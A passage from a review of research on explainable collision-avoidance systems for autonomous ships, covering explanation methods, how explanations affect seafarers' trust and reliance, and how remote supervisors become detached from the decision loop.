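The officers then answered six questions on a scale from 0 to 10, with 5 as neutral. They gave favourable ratings to the explanations overall, to how well these helped them understand the system's reasoning, and to having an alternative to compare. They were less certain that the explanations gave them enough information to accept or decline, perhaps partly because the interface lacked a radar plot, a standard electronic chart and a camera feed. The researchers also warn that some of the approval may be due to novelty.

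In trial 3, own ship met two ships head-on. The three officers who declined the system's proposal wanted to contact those ships and then make a different manoeuvre that broke a COLREGs rule. They may have understood the system's reason, but they objected that the planner could not reach an agreement with another crew and so did not evaluate manoeuvres that depended on one. The only officer who accepted found the comparison with the alternative helpful in deciding.

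These refusals show why the share of accepted manoeuvres is a poor measure of an explanation's quality. A good explanation should sometimes lead the supervisor to refuse a manoeuvre, because it lets them see what the system does not account for.

The explanations also added to the officers' workload. One officer paid little attention to them in the first encounter because the planned trajectory was clear without them. Another officer thought the explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. The extra reading is therefore hardest to justify in simple encounters, and the researchers suggest providing explanations on request.

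Letting officers request explanations would also help determine which alternative manoeuvre to explain. Three of the four officers wanted to select the alternative themselves, and one considered the slower-speed alternatives unnecessary because navigators rarely slow down to avoid a collision, so explaining why the ship did not slow down would seldom be useful.

With four participants and no comparison group, the study can't show that the explanations improved anyone's decisions. The simulated system also had perfect knowledge of the other ships' positions, so the study didn't test the hardest case, which is whether officers can catch a manoeuvre based on a missed or misplaced ship. Own ship was a fast, highly manoeuvrable 8-metre boat, and one participant expected the comparisons to be more valuable on large ships, which respond slowly and make each choice harder to undo.

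### Controllers that learn by trial and error

Engineers wrote the list of costs used by the planner in that study. A controller trained by deep reinforcement learning has no such list for its individual decisions. Training in a simulator gradually adjusts its neural network so that its actions earn more rewards and fewer penalties. Engineers define those rewards and penalties, but the trained network contains no explicit record that it turned because of, for example, Rule 15.

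Yoshioka and Hashimoto (2024), in *Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance*, redesigned such a controller so that parts of its calculation would be readable. It has two networks. The actor chooses the rudder angle, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow, a quantity called the Q-value. An ordinary critic gives one estimate for everything. Theirs adds up separate estimates for reaching the next waypoint and for avoiding each of the other ships:

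Q = Q_waypoint + Q_ship 1 + Q_ship 2 + …

A low value for a ship means that the critic estimates it to be dangerous. Colouring each ship's track by its value maps the estimated danger.

The researchers also used a contrastive explanation that always compares the Q-value of the chosen rudder angle with that of sailing straight on. In one simulated encounter, own ship turned right after 600 seconds, and the value for collision avoidance rose. At 750 seconds it turned left towards its waypoint, which raised the value for the waypoint and lowered the value for collision avoidance. Jose and colleagues' method gives a single reason, whereas these values show a manoeuvre's disadvantages as well as its advantages.

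A second map shows attention, the weight that the actor gives each ship. A ship with a higher weight has more influence on the rudder. The weights always add up to 1, so some ship must receive attention even when none is dangerous. In the same encounter, an overtaking ship received almost all of the attention after own ship had avoided every collision. Yoshioka and Hashimoto therefore multiply each ship's attention by the critic's value for that ship, and call the result the intention.

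Neither map is certain to show the real cause of a manoeuvre. The value map comes from the critic, which shapes the actor during training, but only the actor sets the rudder angle. Attention is part of the calculation that sets the angle, but a weight shows only how much a ship counts, not whether it turns the rudder left or right. The index based on Q-values and the one that includes attention followed similar trends at about 600 seconds but different ones between 200 and 500 seconds. The researchers acknowledge that the interpretation from Q-values is not guaranteed to match the AI's intention, and that attention alone is not the same as intention.

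A more direct test would be to delete one ship from the input and rerun the controller. If the rudder angle stays the same, that ship did not cause the turn. Yoshioka and Hashimoto reject methods based on many such changes as too slow for live use, but engineers could still use them before a voyage to check how often the maps are right.

The evidence does not support the title of Osaka Metropolitan University's announcement of the journal version, *Explainable AI for ship navigation raises trust, decreases human error* (2025). The experiment was a computer simulation without navigators, so it measured neither trust nor human error. The paper leaves evaluation with experts to future work.

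### Fuzzy and logical rules

Written rules seem to be an easier starting point for an explanation. In a fuzzy-logic controller, a rule can apply to a degree. A ship two miles away might count as "close" to a degree of 0.3 and "far" to a degree of 0.7, and the controller blends the actions from the matching rules. A faithful explanation could list the rules that contributed most to the manoeuvre.

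*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Surface Vessels by Fuzzy-Based Collision Avoidance System* (2023) describes a less direct method. Fuzzy rules based on the COLREGs steer the vessel, and a separate model trained on the recorded decisions predicts the reason for each one. That model may be right nearly every time, but its explanations are still predictions about another program. They are most likely to be wrong in situations unlike the training data, when a supervisor most needs a correct explanation.

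Later work has moved towards fuzzy controllers that learn from people. *Learning human collision avoidance behavior for autonomous ships* (2026) trains separate models for crossing, head-on and overtaking encounters on data from navigators in a bridge simulator. It then uses Sobol indices to measure how much of the variation in a model's output comes from each input. Geometric variables dominate in crossing and overtaking encounters. In head-on encounters, the inputs interact more strongly, so explaining a manoeuvre by a single factor would leave out much of its cause.

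These indices describe the model's behaviour over many encounters. An engineer can use them to learn that geometry usually determines the rudder command in a crossing, but not why the ship is turning now. They also don't reveal the navigators' reasons, because the model learned from what the navigators did with the rudder.

A system that reasons by exact logic can show every step that led to its advice. El-Mihoub, Tholen and colleagues, in *Logic Programming for Developing an Interactive Explainable Naval Decision Support System*, encode the encounter rules in Prolog, a programming language that derives conclusions from stated facts. Their system advises the crew but does not steer the ship. For each recommendation, the user can choose a short summary, a fuller account or the list of facts behind it, and can also change the situation to see how the advice would change. With suitable settings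 and complete, consistent data, the system correctly classified all 101 pairs of ships in a standard set of 55 test scenarios.

An explanation can be wrong even if its conclusion can be traced back to the facts. The published code for summarising a crossing describes one vessel as approaching from the other's starboard side, then says that this vessel must give way, when Rule 15 gives that duty to the other vessel. A sample summary elsewhere in the paper names the right ship, so the error may be confined to the printed code. Even so, it shows that a system can reason correctly and still give the supervisor a false explanation if nobody checks the wording.

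The trace also leaves out the designers' choices, such as how wide to make the sector "ahead" of a ship, which the COLREGs do not define. El-Mihoub and colleagues found that their system worked best with about 7° to 8° on either side of the bow. With a narrower sector it missed head-on encounters, and with a wider one it missed crossings. A small change in this angle can therefore change which rule the explanation cites and what the ship must do, since a ship that would stand on in a crossing has to turn in a head-on meeting.

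Length is also a problem, since the fact list for a single head-on encounter has eleven entries. Zhang and colleagues report the view that even a fully transparent AI is not necessarily explainable, because users have to take in the explanation and accept it. The full list may be useful in an investigation, but a supervisor with two minutes left to act would do better with the summary, provided it names the right ship.

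### Explanations in conversation

A conversational interface would let people ask their own questions. Most maritime work on such interfaces concerns communication between ships, such as an officer on another vessel asking what the autonomous ship intends, but whether the answers faithfully reflect the system's decision-making is equally a question for a supervisor.

*Automation Transparency For Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships Through Conversational User Interfaces* (Hodne and Skåden, 2022) describes a prototype built with GPT-3, an early large language model, and tested with nine ship officers and vessel traffic operators. The researchers gave the model the ship's decisions in written instructions. In one trial of the model, these included a decision to slow down and let the other ship go first. When the tester asked about its intention, the model repeated that decision in fluent English.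 The answer was correct because the researchers had supplied it, and the model had no access to any calculation that could have produced it.

In a later ship-simulator study, *Conversational user interfaces for maritime autonomous surface ships*, Hodne, Skåden and colleagues (2024) found that when people asked for information the model had not been given, its answers were coherent, but some were inaccurate or wrong because it had no connection to an autonomy system. Participants also found the model less trustworthy than a human officer, partly because it seemed unable to collaborate. The three officers who declined the manoeuvre in trial 3 had wanted a system that could collaborate.

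SWZ Maritime's *UK trials voice for uncrewed vessels* (2025) describes a project to let uncrewed vessels talk to other ships through language models, with trials in the Plymouth and Portsmouth areas. Fluent speech over the radio will make it harder for listeners to notice when an answer is not based on the ship's plan.

Some researchers let the language model make the decision as well. In *CORALL*, Agyei, Sarhadi and Naeem give the model the range, CPA, TCPA and a risk score for each ship. The model returns the COLREGs rule that applies, an action and an explanation. The control software reads only the action, which it converts to +1 for starboard, −1 for port or 0 for standing on. Because the explanation has no effect on the rudder, it could be wrong even when the turn is correct.

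A language model writes its reply from beginning to end, and each part can influence what follows. The rule comes before the action, so it may have helped to determine the action. The wording of the explanation, which comes afterwards, cannot have caused the choice, although it may describe the same considerations. A separate formula, not the model, sets the size of the turn from the distance and bearing of the other ship. If a supervisor asked the model why the ship turned 30° and not 60°, its answer would be a guess.

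It would be safer for the planner to supply the reasons and for the language model to handle only the conversation. If the supervisor asked, "Why not slow down?", the language model would pass "reduced speed" to the planner as the characteristic to compare. The planner would find the lowest-cost slower candidate and return the differences in cost, which the language model would put into words. The wording could still be wrong, so the display should show the figures beside the sentence for the supervisor to compare.

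## Trust and reliance: does understanding the system lead to using it well?

A supervisor who has read the reasons for the 30° starboard turn still has to decide whether to let the ship make it. Designers often expect that explanations will help supervisors understand the system, and that this understanding will lead them to trust it as much as it deserves and step in only when they should.

### An attitude and a behaviour

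Much of this research uses John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition of trust as the attitude that another agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behavior, such as a supervisor letting a collision-avoidance system act or following its advice. Researchers use the narrower term "compliance" for following a particular recommendation.

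Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the current situation. A supervisor who trusts the system too much (overtrust) may leave it to navigate among small boats that it detects poorly. One who trusts it too little (undertrust) may steer by hand through encounters that the system handles better. The same person can make both mistakes on one watch, because a system may be excellent with large ships in open water and poor with wooden fishing boats.

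A supervisor can trust a system and still overrule it. Suppose the supervisor in the crossing encounter has watched the system make hundreds of sound turns and trusts it in open water. As the system proposes the 30° starboard turn, the other ship's officer announces by radio a turn to port, towards the south-west, to pick up a pilot. The software's prediction still has that ship holding its course. If the other ship turns immediately, own ship will pass 1.6 miles from it by holding course but only 0.6 miles from it by making the proposed turn. The supervisor therefore stops the turn and watches the radar, ready to turn to starboard if the other ship does not turn as announced. The proposal was sound given the information the software had, so the supervisor has no reason to trust the system less in the next encounter.

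The reverse also happens. A supervisor who doubts the system may let it carry on because another ship needs attention more urgently.

### The argument in four steps

The usual case for transparency as a route to safe supervision has four premises:

1. Showing the system's reasoning improves the supervisor's understanding.
2. Better understanding adjusts the supervisor's trust.
3. The adjusted trust matches the system's reliability.
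4. Trust that matches reliability produces the right interventions.

The conclusion depends on all four, and any one could fail while the others hold. For example, a clear display might greatly improve a supervisor's understanding without changing their trust, or it might raise their trust in an untrustworthy system.

### From reasoning to understanding

The premise that transparency improves situation awareness has the best support. In a 2024 experiment with 34 navigators, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues found that participants had better situation awareness when the display showed more of the system's reasoning.

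In an earlier study, *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships* (Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset, 2023), seven deck-officer students saw only a proposed route on a chart. When rating how easily they understood the way the system had reached its suggestion, they gave an average of 59 on a scale from 0 to 100. They said the traffic and the COLREGs usually made the route self-explanatory.

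That stopped working when several ships were involved, and five of the seven students found those suggestions much harder to follow. In one scenario, two ships approached from starboard, and the students thought the system was turning to port to pass ahead of both. The route passed behind the first ship and then turned to port to leave more room for the second. A label on each ship saying "pass astern" or "pass ahead" might have prevented the misreading.

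The students rated the importance of understanding the system's reasoning at 87, but their own understanding of how it built its picture of the traffic at only 40. All of them wanted to fast-forward a manoeuvre to see its outcome, and four asked which COLREGs rule the system was applying. Madsen's later work on transparency layers (2025) found that such additions improved the three levels of awareness unevenly.

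### From understanding to trust

Navigators expect understanding to affect their trust. Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Navigators’ views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation*, interviewed 19 Swedish navigators, seven of them still students, after simulator exercises with and without a decision aid. The aid, developed by the marine technology company Wärtsilä, proposed changes of course or speed. Participants repeatedly described it as a "black box" that people would hesitate to trust, and wanted to know how and why it produced its suggestions. But people can be wrong about what would change their minds, so these expectations need to be tested.

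In *When Transparency Fails*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2022) tested a simple form of transparency, a confidence rating beside each recommendation. Their *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) gives a fuller account, including the design and numbers.

Fifty-six psychology undergraduates played a simplified collision-avoidance game online. In each of 40 trials, the student's ship met one other ship. An aid recommended a left turn, a right turn or no turn, and the student chose whether to follow it. The aid balanced passing distance, deviation from course and the collision rules. Of its 32 recommendations to turn, 24 were correct and eight were wrong, meaning the opposite turn would have scored better on those three measures combined.

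Half of the students also saw the aid's confidence ratings, which ranked the problems correctly by difficulty. Easy problems had ratings of 75% to 80% and no errors, while the hardest had ratings of 65% to 69% and errors 41% of the time.

| Measure | With confidence rating | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed, overall | 75.3% | 72.2% |
| Correct turn advice followed | 76.2% | 74.5% |
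| Wrong turn advice followed | 60.6% | 51.3% |
| Trust, on a 10-point scale | 7.2 | 8.1 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. For overall compliance, the results were about three times as likely if the rating had no effect as if it had one (a Bayes factor of 0.32). For wrong advice, the evidence against an effect was weaker, at about two to one, so the ratings may still have made students somewhat more inclined to accept a bad recommendation. The ratings did not make their manoeuvres measurably safer.

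Understanding may still affect trust. A percentage shows the aid's confidence but not the reasons for it, and the researchers did not test whether seeing it helped the students understand the aid. The percentages also varied much less than the aid's accuracy, which ranged from about 59% on the hardest problems to 100% on the easiest. A student who saw 67% on one trial and 77% on another had little sign of so large a difference.

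The students may not have needed the rating to recognise a hard problem. Across both groups, they followed 81% of recommendations on easy problems, 73% on moderate ones and 64% on hard ones. Pharmer and colleagues had expected the opposite, reasoning that people rely more on a machine when they find a task difficult. They suggest that the students noticed the aid's errors and lost trust in it, and perhaps overestimated their own ability.

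Another experiment in the 2025 article, with 72 students, seems more favourable to transparency. The researchers first explained to the students that the aid took the collision rules into account. The students then followed 61% of its correct recommendations to turn left, even though turning left broke the rule they had learned, to pass behind the other ship. The article compares this with 48% in an earlier study, *Decision Aiding for Nautical Collision Avoidance* (Wickens, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2020), and attributes the difference to the explanation.

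That comparison is weak because the researchers had changed the algorithm as well as the instructions, and the students being compared took part in different studies. The article also gives a second figure for left-turn compliance in the 2020 work, 63%, which would mean there was no increase. The two figures may differ because the 2020 paper covers two experiments with different algorithms. More compliance with left turns is also not clearly an improvement, since an officer who refused to pass ahead of another ship in a real crossing might well be right.

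The survey for *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, published in September 2026, also found little change in seafarers' trust between a clear encounter and a crowded one with four more vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy (p = 0.94). The 66 respondents completed a trust questionnaire after each encounter. They tended to disagree that the assistant was deceptive or unreliable, but were neutral about statements expressing positive trust. Neither age nor sea experience made a significant difference.

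Respondents also found the output easy to understand, but the survey can't establish that they understood it without trusting it, because nobody rated their trust in an assistant that gave no reasons. The assistant was also always correct, so respondents never had cause to trust it less.

### From adjusted trust to accurate trust

Trust responds more clearly to what the ship does. *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation in collision avoidance* (Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Delft University of Technology in which 26 seafarers watched a simulated bulk carrier as a container ship approached from its starboard side. The researchers told them the bulk carrier was autonomous, but an experienced operator was steering it according to a script.

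The bulk carrier avoided a collision every time, either by turning to starboard early, at the usual time or at the last feasible moment, or by turning to port at the usual time. After each run, the seafarers rated their trust from 1 to 7 at five stages: the start, routine navigation, the decision to avoid the other ship, the manoeuvre itself and the end.

Average trust stayed close to the middle of the scale, between 3.6 and 3.9. It rose slightly during routine navigation, dropped when the ship decided on its manoeuvre, stayed low while the ship carried it out and partly recovered at the end. The seafarers trusted the ship more when it turned to starboard at the usual time than when it turned to port (p < 0.001). Average trust was also lower for early and last-moment turns, but the paper reports no significant difference for them.

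The lower trust after a port turn looks like good calibration. Although the manoeuvre ended safely, a supervisor should take such a turn by a give-way ship as a warning. The drop in trust at the moment of decision is harder to justify, because it did not differ detectably between the four manoeuvres (p = 0.73). Trust seems to have fallen at the same stages for the textbook starboard turn as for the port turn. The seafarers may have been responding more to the danger of the encounter than to the quality of the decision, although a sample of 26 could easily miss a modest difference between manoeuvres.

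Song and colleagues also asked five questions about different aspects of trust and used factor analysis, a method that groups answers that rise and fall together. They found two groups. The first, which they named System Competence, covered dependability, predictability, resemblance to a trained human operator, and faith in the ship's ability to handle future encounters. The second, Situational Safety, contained only the safety question. System Competence correlated with trust at every stage (r between 0.51 and 0.64), while Situational Safety correlated with it only at the start.

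The second factor may partly reflect the wording of its only question, which asked how *unsafe* people felt. The other questions were worded positively, and people often answer reversed questions differently. However, a supervisor could also think a system competent and still feel unsafe in a particular encounter.

Trust at one stage correlated strongly with trust at the stage before, at 0.69 between the start and routine navigation and 0.90 between the decision and the manoeuvre. The researchers statistically modelled trust at each stage as depending on trust at the previous one, so that trust lost at the decision carries through to the end. If this model is right, a supervisor who dislikes the choice of manoeuvre will probably distrust its execution too, however well the ship performs it.

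The strength of the carry-over is uncertain because participants rated all five stages after the run. Someone who disliked the port turn could have rated the earlier stages lower in hindsight. The paper also gives its sample as 26 but lists groups of 20 in its table of conditions, so it is hard to tell how many people saw each order of events.

Other studies suggest that the order of events affects trust, which is a problem for calibration. In Aylward and colleagues' exercises, navigators warmed to the aid when its suggestions matched what they already planned, and one called it a "buddy". When an early suggestion differed from their plan, they strongly criticised the suggestion and soon dismissed the aid, in some cases as dangerous. Navigators who had agreed with the aid early on were more tolerant of odd suggestions later.

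Two navigators could therefore see the same ten suggestions in a different order and end up trusting the software to very different degrees. A navigator's agreement with an aid is also a poor guide to the aid's reliability, because a navigator who has misjudged an encounter will approve of an aid that makes the same mistake and mark down one that is right.

Individual differences were just as large among Madsen and colleagues' seven students. In four of the eight scenarios, the researchers deliberately gave them a suggestion that avoided a collision but was not the best solution. The students' ratings of the system's accuracy, on a scale from very bad to very good, ranged from 20 to 88 out of 100. Two of the seven said that no suggestion had been misleading. On average, the students rated the system's trustworthiness at 58 but their comfort with relying on it for critical decisions at only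 44, so they evidently applied a stricter standard when more was at stake. These scales don't measure the percentage of correct suggestions, and no particular score would have been the right one, but ratings of 20 and 88 can't both be a good match for the same system.

### From accurate trust to the right intervention

Even perfectly calibrated trust would not be enough for a supervisor to know which manoeuvre to stop. Researchers often judge calibration by comparing how often people follow an aid's recommendations with how reliable the aid is, and Pharmer and colleagues aimed to bring the two closer together for students. But a compliance rate doesn't show which recommendations people follow.

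Two operators can follow an aid's advice equally often and still differ in how well they choose. Suppose an aid picks the better of two turns 75% of the time. An operator who follows a random 75% of its advice will make the better turn in 62.5% of cases (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). An operator who follows it only when it is right will also follow 75% of its advice, but will make the better turn every time. An operator who always follows it will make the better turn in 75% of cases.

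The students in the confidence-rating experiment followed 74% of recommendations to turn, by the article's count, and 75% of those recommendations were correct. Both groups followed more than half of the wrong advice, even though these overall rates matched almost perfectly. If each refusal meant turning the other way, the published rates imply that the students chose the better turn about 67% of the time with the rating and 68% without it, compared with 75% if they had always followed the aid.

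Students who followed a wrong recommendation passed the other ship at 56 to 58 pixels on average, while those who rejected it passed closer, at about 21. The "wrong" advice in this game evidently didn't lead to collisions, so the experiment can't show whether people would notice advice that does.

Trust also predicts behaviour only loosely. Across the two experiments in the 2025 article, the correlation between a student's trust and compliance ranged from 0.45 to 0.67, so trust accounted for 20% to 45% of the variation in compliance. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both and found that the correlation across people was quite low on average. Workload, the stakes and confidence in one's own skill also influence how much people rely on automation.

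Palbar Misas, Hopcraft and colleagues (2024), in *Future of maritime autonomy*, studied 75 final-year navigation cadets and a small group of serving navigators. In a questionnaire, 82.5% of the cadets said they trusted their navigation systems only slightly. Teams then took a container ship through fog off Land's End in England in a bridge simulator, while the researchers falsified the ship's satellite position, moving it 300 metres further east every two minutes.

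Cadets and navigators with moderate experience took eight minutes on average to notice the fault, by which time the error was 1.2 kilometres. They could have found it much sooner by laying the radar picture over the electronic chart, because the two coastlines would not have matched. Some had doubts but did not know how to check the position. Senior navigators spotted the fault almost at once, and confirmed and reported it within 15 seconds. They then worked out the ship's position by hand from radar ranges and bearings.

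A third of the serving navigators said they trusted their systems strongly, compared with 12.5% of the cadets. The navigators' figure is based on only a few people, but their advantage seems to have come from their habit of checking rather than a more sceptical attitude. The researchers also suggest that cadets may have assumed their instructor had set up the equipment correctly, as a new officer might on joining a ship.

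The fault's visibility also mattered. In a second exercise, the rudder jammed hard to port as the ship entered the port of Valencia. Every team noticed within seconds, although they hesitated for about 40 seconds before starting an emergency response. A false position gives no such obvious sign. It would also mislead a collision and grounding avoidance system that had no other position source to check it against. The system could then clearly and accurately explain why it was following a route that actually led out of the traffic lane.

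Seafarers who responded to the 2026 survey named jamming and false satellite signals among their concerns about AI assistants. The cadets trusted their equipment only slightly, and their case shows that general wariness may help little unless people can also test what they see.

### Explanations that help without changing trust

Someone who favours explanations can accept all this and still argue that an explanation may help a supervisor judge a particular manoeuvre, whatever their general attitude to the system. In the example of the ship about to pick up a pilot, the display would only need to show "assumes target holds course". The supervisor, who has just heard otherwise on the radio, would know that the plan is out of date and could stop the turn without trusting the system any more or less than before.

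This is a good reply, and some evidence supports it. The awareness navigators gained in the 2024 experiment has value whether or not their trust changed. Pharmer and colleagues describe their result as an exception to a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens, which found that transparency generally makes people and automation more accurate when they work together.

Navigators also find uses for systems they don't fully trust. The navigators in Aylward and colleagues' study all agreed that no algorithm can have seamanship, the practical judgment of an experienced mariner. They still valued the aid's "play ahead" function, which let them see how a manoeuvre would unfold. One student in Madsen and colleagues' study wanted such a system on board even though it might not find the best solution, because it gave "an indication of the danger".

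The reply replaces the last three premises with the single premise that a supervisor who understands a faulty plan will stop it, which researchers have barely tested at sea. Trust still matters, because a supervisor can't examine every plan in detail, and trust influences which ones they examine at all. Someone who knows that the system is weak with small boats will look harder at its plans near a fishing harbour, and can spend less time on those involving a lone tanker in open water. Specific knowledge of where the system fails is much more useful for choosing which plans to examine than a general feeling of confidence.

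### Why higher trust is the wrong goal

Developers want people to trust their systems because people won't use a system they think is dangerous. Undertrust can also be dangerous at sea. In the experiment with 72 students, those who followed correct advice to turn passed the other ship at an average distance of 61 pixels, compared with 32 for those who rejected it.

An explanation that makes supervisors more willing to accept manoeuvres, without helping them tell sound ones from faulty ones, will also make them accept more faulty ones. Suppose a system proposes 100 manoeuvres, of which 95 are sound and five are faulty, and a persuasive new display raises acceptance of both kinds from 90% to 98%. The supervisor now refuses about two sound manoeuvres instead of nine or ten, which saves time. But the chance of stopping any given faulty manoeuvre falls from 10% to 2%, and the display would still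 look like a success on a trust questionnaire.

One respondent to the 2026 survey expected the assistant to give young officers confidence in making the safest decision, while another feared that the officer of the watch "would stop thinking by himself". The survey's conclusion is that developers should aim for calibrated reliance instead of ever more trust.

Song and colleagues lean further towards building trust. They advise developers to keep trust from falling during an encounter, and they recommend timely manoeuvres that follow the COLREGs. The advice on manoeuvres is sound, but trust should not always be preserved. The seafarers who lost confidence when the ship turned to port had good reason to, and a display that restored their confidence would have done harm. The researchers themselves associate lower trust with more frequent manual checks, and a manual check would have exposed the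 false position off Land's End.

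## Operator detachment: how supervisors fall out of the decision loop

The cadets off Land's End knew they were in an exercise, and they still took eight minutes to notice the false position. A supervisor who has watched a ship steer itself correctly for hours or weeks is less likely to think of checking its position. Researchers describe supervisors as detached, or out of the loop, when they are no longer actively involved in decisions but remain responsible for them. In 2025, Madsen and colleagues observed a tendency towards passive decision-making, which may be the start of this detachment.

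### Four forms of detachment

Operator detachment covers several conditions that all end in a late or poor takeover. The table uses the crossing encounter to distinguish four of them. This time the system has failed to propose the 30° starboard turn, so the supervisor has to make it. The times are approximate and come from the studies discussed below.

| Form | What the supervisor does | How soon it sets in |
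|---|---|---|
| Lapsed attention | Looks at the radar without noticing the other ship, then reacts normally once an alarm sounds | After about half an hour of watching a quiet screen |
| Lost situation awareness | Takes control promptly, then has to work out which ship gives way and how long is left | As soon as the supervisor turns to something else |
| Faded skill | Knows that a starboard turn is right, but turns too little or swings past the new course | After days to months without steering |
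| Lost ship sense | Orders a turn that looks right on the chart, unaware of how heavily the ship is already rolling | On moving ashore |

Each form of detachment needs its own remedy. An alarm can bring back a supervisor's attention in a second, but it can't restore skill. Supervisors can keep up their skills through regular practice and still not know what a ship has been doing for the past hour.

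Some supervisors also start outside the loop instead of drifting out of it. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* makes this point about remote operators of road vehicles, who need time to find out what has gone wrong before acting. A ship's passive-control operator, who stands by until the system requests help, is in the same position.

### What people lose by moving ashore

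Officers on a bridge judge how a ship is doing partly by feeling it roll, pitch and slam, by looking out of the window and by noticing how slowly the hull responds to the helm. Man, Lundh and colleagues (2015) call this ability "ship sense" in *From desk to field*, which describes what happened when experienced people had to work without it. Four master mariners and a ship's engineer spent two days in a prototype control centre built for MUNIN, a European research project on uncrewed bulk carriers. The operator's workstation had a dashboard for each of six ships, with coloured flags for anything abnormal.

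One operator missed an alarm while busy with something else. Another participant said that without a sound "we probably would miss it". Participants found it hard to verify what the screens showed because they couldn't feel the waves or hear the engines. One had no sense of urgency until events were moving fast.

Distance caused only part of the difficulty. Some alarms came late because the researchers had set the thresholds badly, and the interface had technical faults. No comparison group handled the same events from a bridge, so the trial can't show how much of the difficulty came from missing ship sense. But in 2025 Zhang and colleagues still listed the loss of motion cues and outside view among the problems of remote operators, and Lynch (2025), in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, expects the loss to make operators more dependent on their technical systems.

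Veitch, Dybvik and colleagues (2022), in *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, give an example of ship sense. They interviewed five navigators on two Norwegian car ferries that cross automatically, which they call the *Korsvika* and the *Vikhammer*. One navigator switches to manual steering when it is windy, heading a little north and then a little south across the waves, because passengers can fall when the ferry rolls. The automation could have made the crossing, but to reach the same decision as the navigator, a supervisor ashore would need a roll measurement on the screen and a reason to look at it.

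### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known account of why supervisors fail is by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*. She was writing about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Reliable automation leaves the operator little to do except watch it.
2. People with little to do lose their attention, their picture of the process and their skill.
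3. Automation needs help when something unusual is happening, and dealing with that takes more attention and skill than normal running.
4. The operator is therefore weakest when most needed.

Citing vigilance research from 1950, Bainbridge says that even highly motivated people can't effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms therefore have to do the basic monitoring, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarms fail.

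An operator's picture of the process includes the predictions and decisions they have already worked out, as well as readings, and it takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants may arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant is doing. An operator who must act quickly after a long period of monitoring has no time to prepare this way.

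An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects. An expert who has spent a long time only watching may start to perform like a novice, and then can't easily tell whether an unexpected response comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy action.

She also describes a problem that would remain even if operators never got bored. Engineers install the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, and then ask a person to check its decisions. That person can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable. In the crossing encounter, a supervisor can see that a 30° starboard turn is reasonable, but can't recalculate every candidate the planner rejected in the last five seconds.

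Bainbridge ran no experiment of her own for the paper, and a ship differs from a chemical plant. Each premise needs testing at sea.

### How much work the automation leaves

Whether the first premise holds depends on where the ship is. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, thinks a mature autonomous ship would have to run in automatic mode 99% of the time. On an ocean passage, the supervisor might see no other ship for most of a watch. But dense traffic keeps a watch officer almost fully occupied today, and Porathe expects the same for an operator ashore.

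The ferries' automation left people with plenty to look for. The *Korsvika* crossed and docked by itself on 50% to 70% of its trips, but it could not avoid collisions by itself, so its navigators had to watch for small boats and press "MANUAL" when one came too close. A collision-avoidance system would do most of that work, so the premise that supervisors have little to look for becomes more accurate as the system improves.

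Managers may relieve boredom by giving each supervisor more ships, but a supervisor who is busy with one ship is out of the loop on the others. Porathe accepts this as a normal part of the working day in a remote operations centre. A supervisor can therefore have a great deal to do and still take no part in the decisions of the ship that is about to need help.

### Half an hour in front of a screen

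Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) report the most direct maritime test of the claim about attention in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*. They had 32 people supervise simulated vessels from a shore control laboratory in Norway and varied five conditions.

| Factor | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Navigators or gamers | Both had useful skills, and neither group excelled over the other |
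| Monitoring before the event | 5 or 30 minutes | Boredom changed, with minor effects on performance |
| Vessels supervised | One or three | Performance was worse with three |
| Time to act | 20 or 60 seconds | Performance was worse with 20 |
| Decision support | Available or not | Performance was worse without it |

Each participant dealt with two events. In the first, the automation detected the danger and handed over control. In the second, the participant had to notice the danger and take control unprompted.

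*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) analyses the collisions in what appears to be the same experiment and describes the scenario in detail. The vessel was a virtual copy of milliAmpere2, an 8.4-metre passenger ferry that crosses a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. Sixteen of the participants held a navigation licence and sixteen regularly played video games.

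When a boat came within 40 metres, the ferry slowed to a stop to let it pass. That put the ferry on a collision course with a second boat approaching at about 5 knots. The system could handle one boat but not two, so the participant had to press a button for manual control and steer clear with a joystick. At 5 knots, a boat 20 seconds away is at a distance of about 50 metres, and one 60 seconds away is at about 150 metres.

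The second boat hit the ferry in 13 sessions, ten times before the participant had taken control and three times after. The time available had the largest effect on takeover, followed by task complexity and whether the system gave a warning. Boredom had a significant effect only in combination with the time available.

*Human Factor Influences on Supervisory Control of Remotely Operated and Autonomous Vessels*, an earlier version of the main study by Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2023), also reports in its summary that monitoring time influenced performance when combined with time pressure. The summary emphasises the long wait more than the published article does. The earlier version also found some advantage for gamers in combination with the number of vessels and decision support.

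These accounts are compatible if half an hour of boredom slows people by a few seconds. That delay may decide the outcome when they have 20 seconds to respond, but it hardly matters when they have a minute. The experiment spread 32 people over five factors, so it could also have missed a modest effect of monitoring time alone.

Cheng and colleagues chose conditions of 5 and 30 minutes because earlier research suggested that people stay vigilant for the first 5 minutes and have probably lost vigilance after 20 to 30. The longer condition therefore ended at about the point where the decline should have become noticeable. It is unclear whether half an hour can represent a traditional sea watch, which lasts four hours and is repeated day after day.

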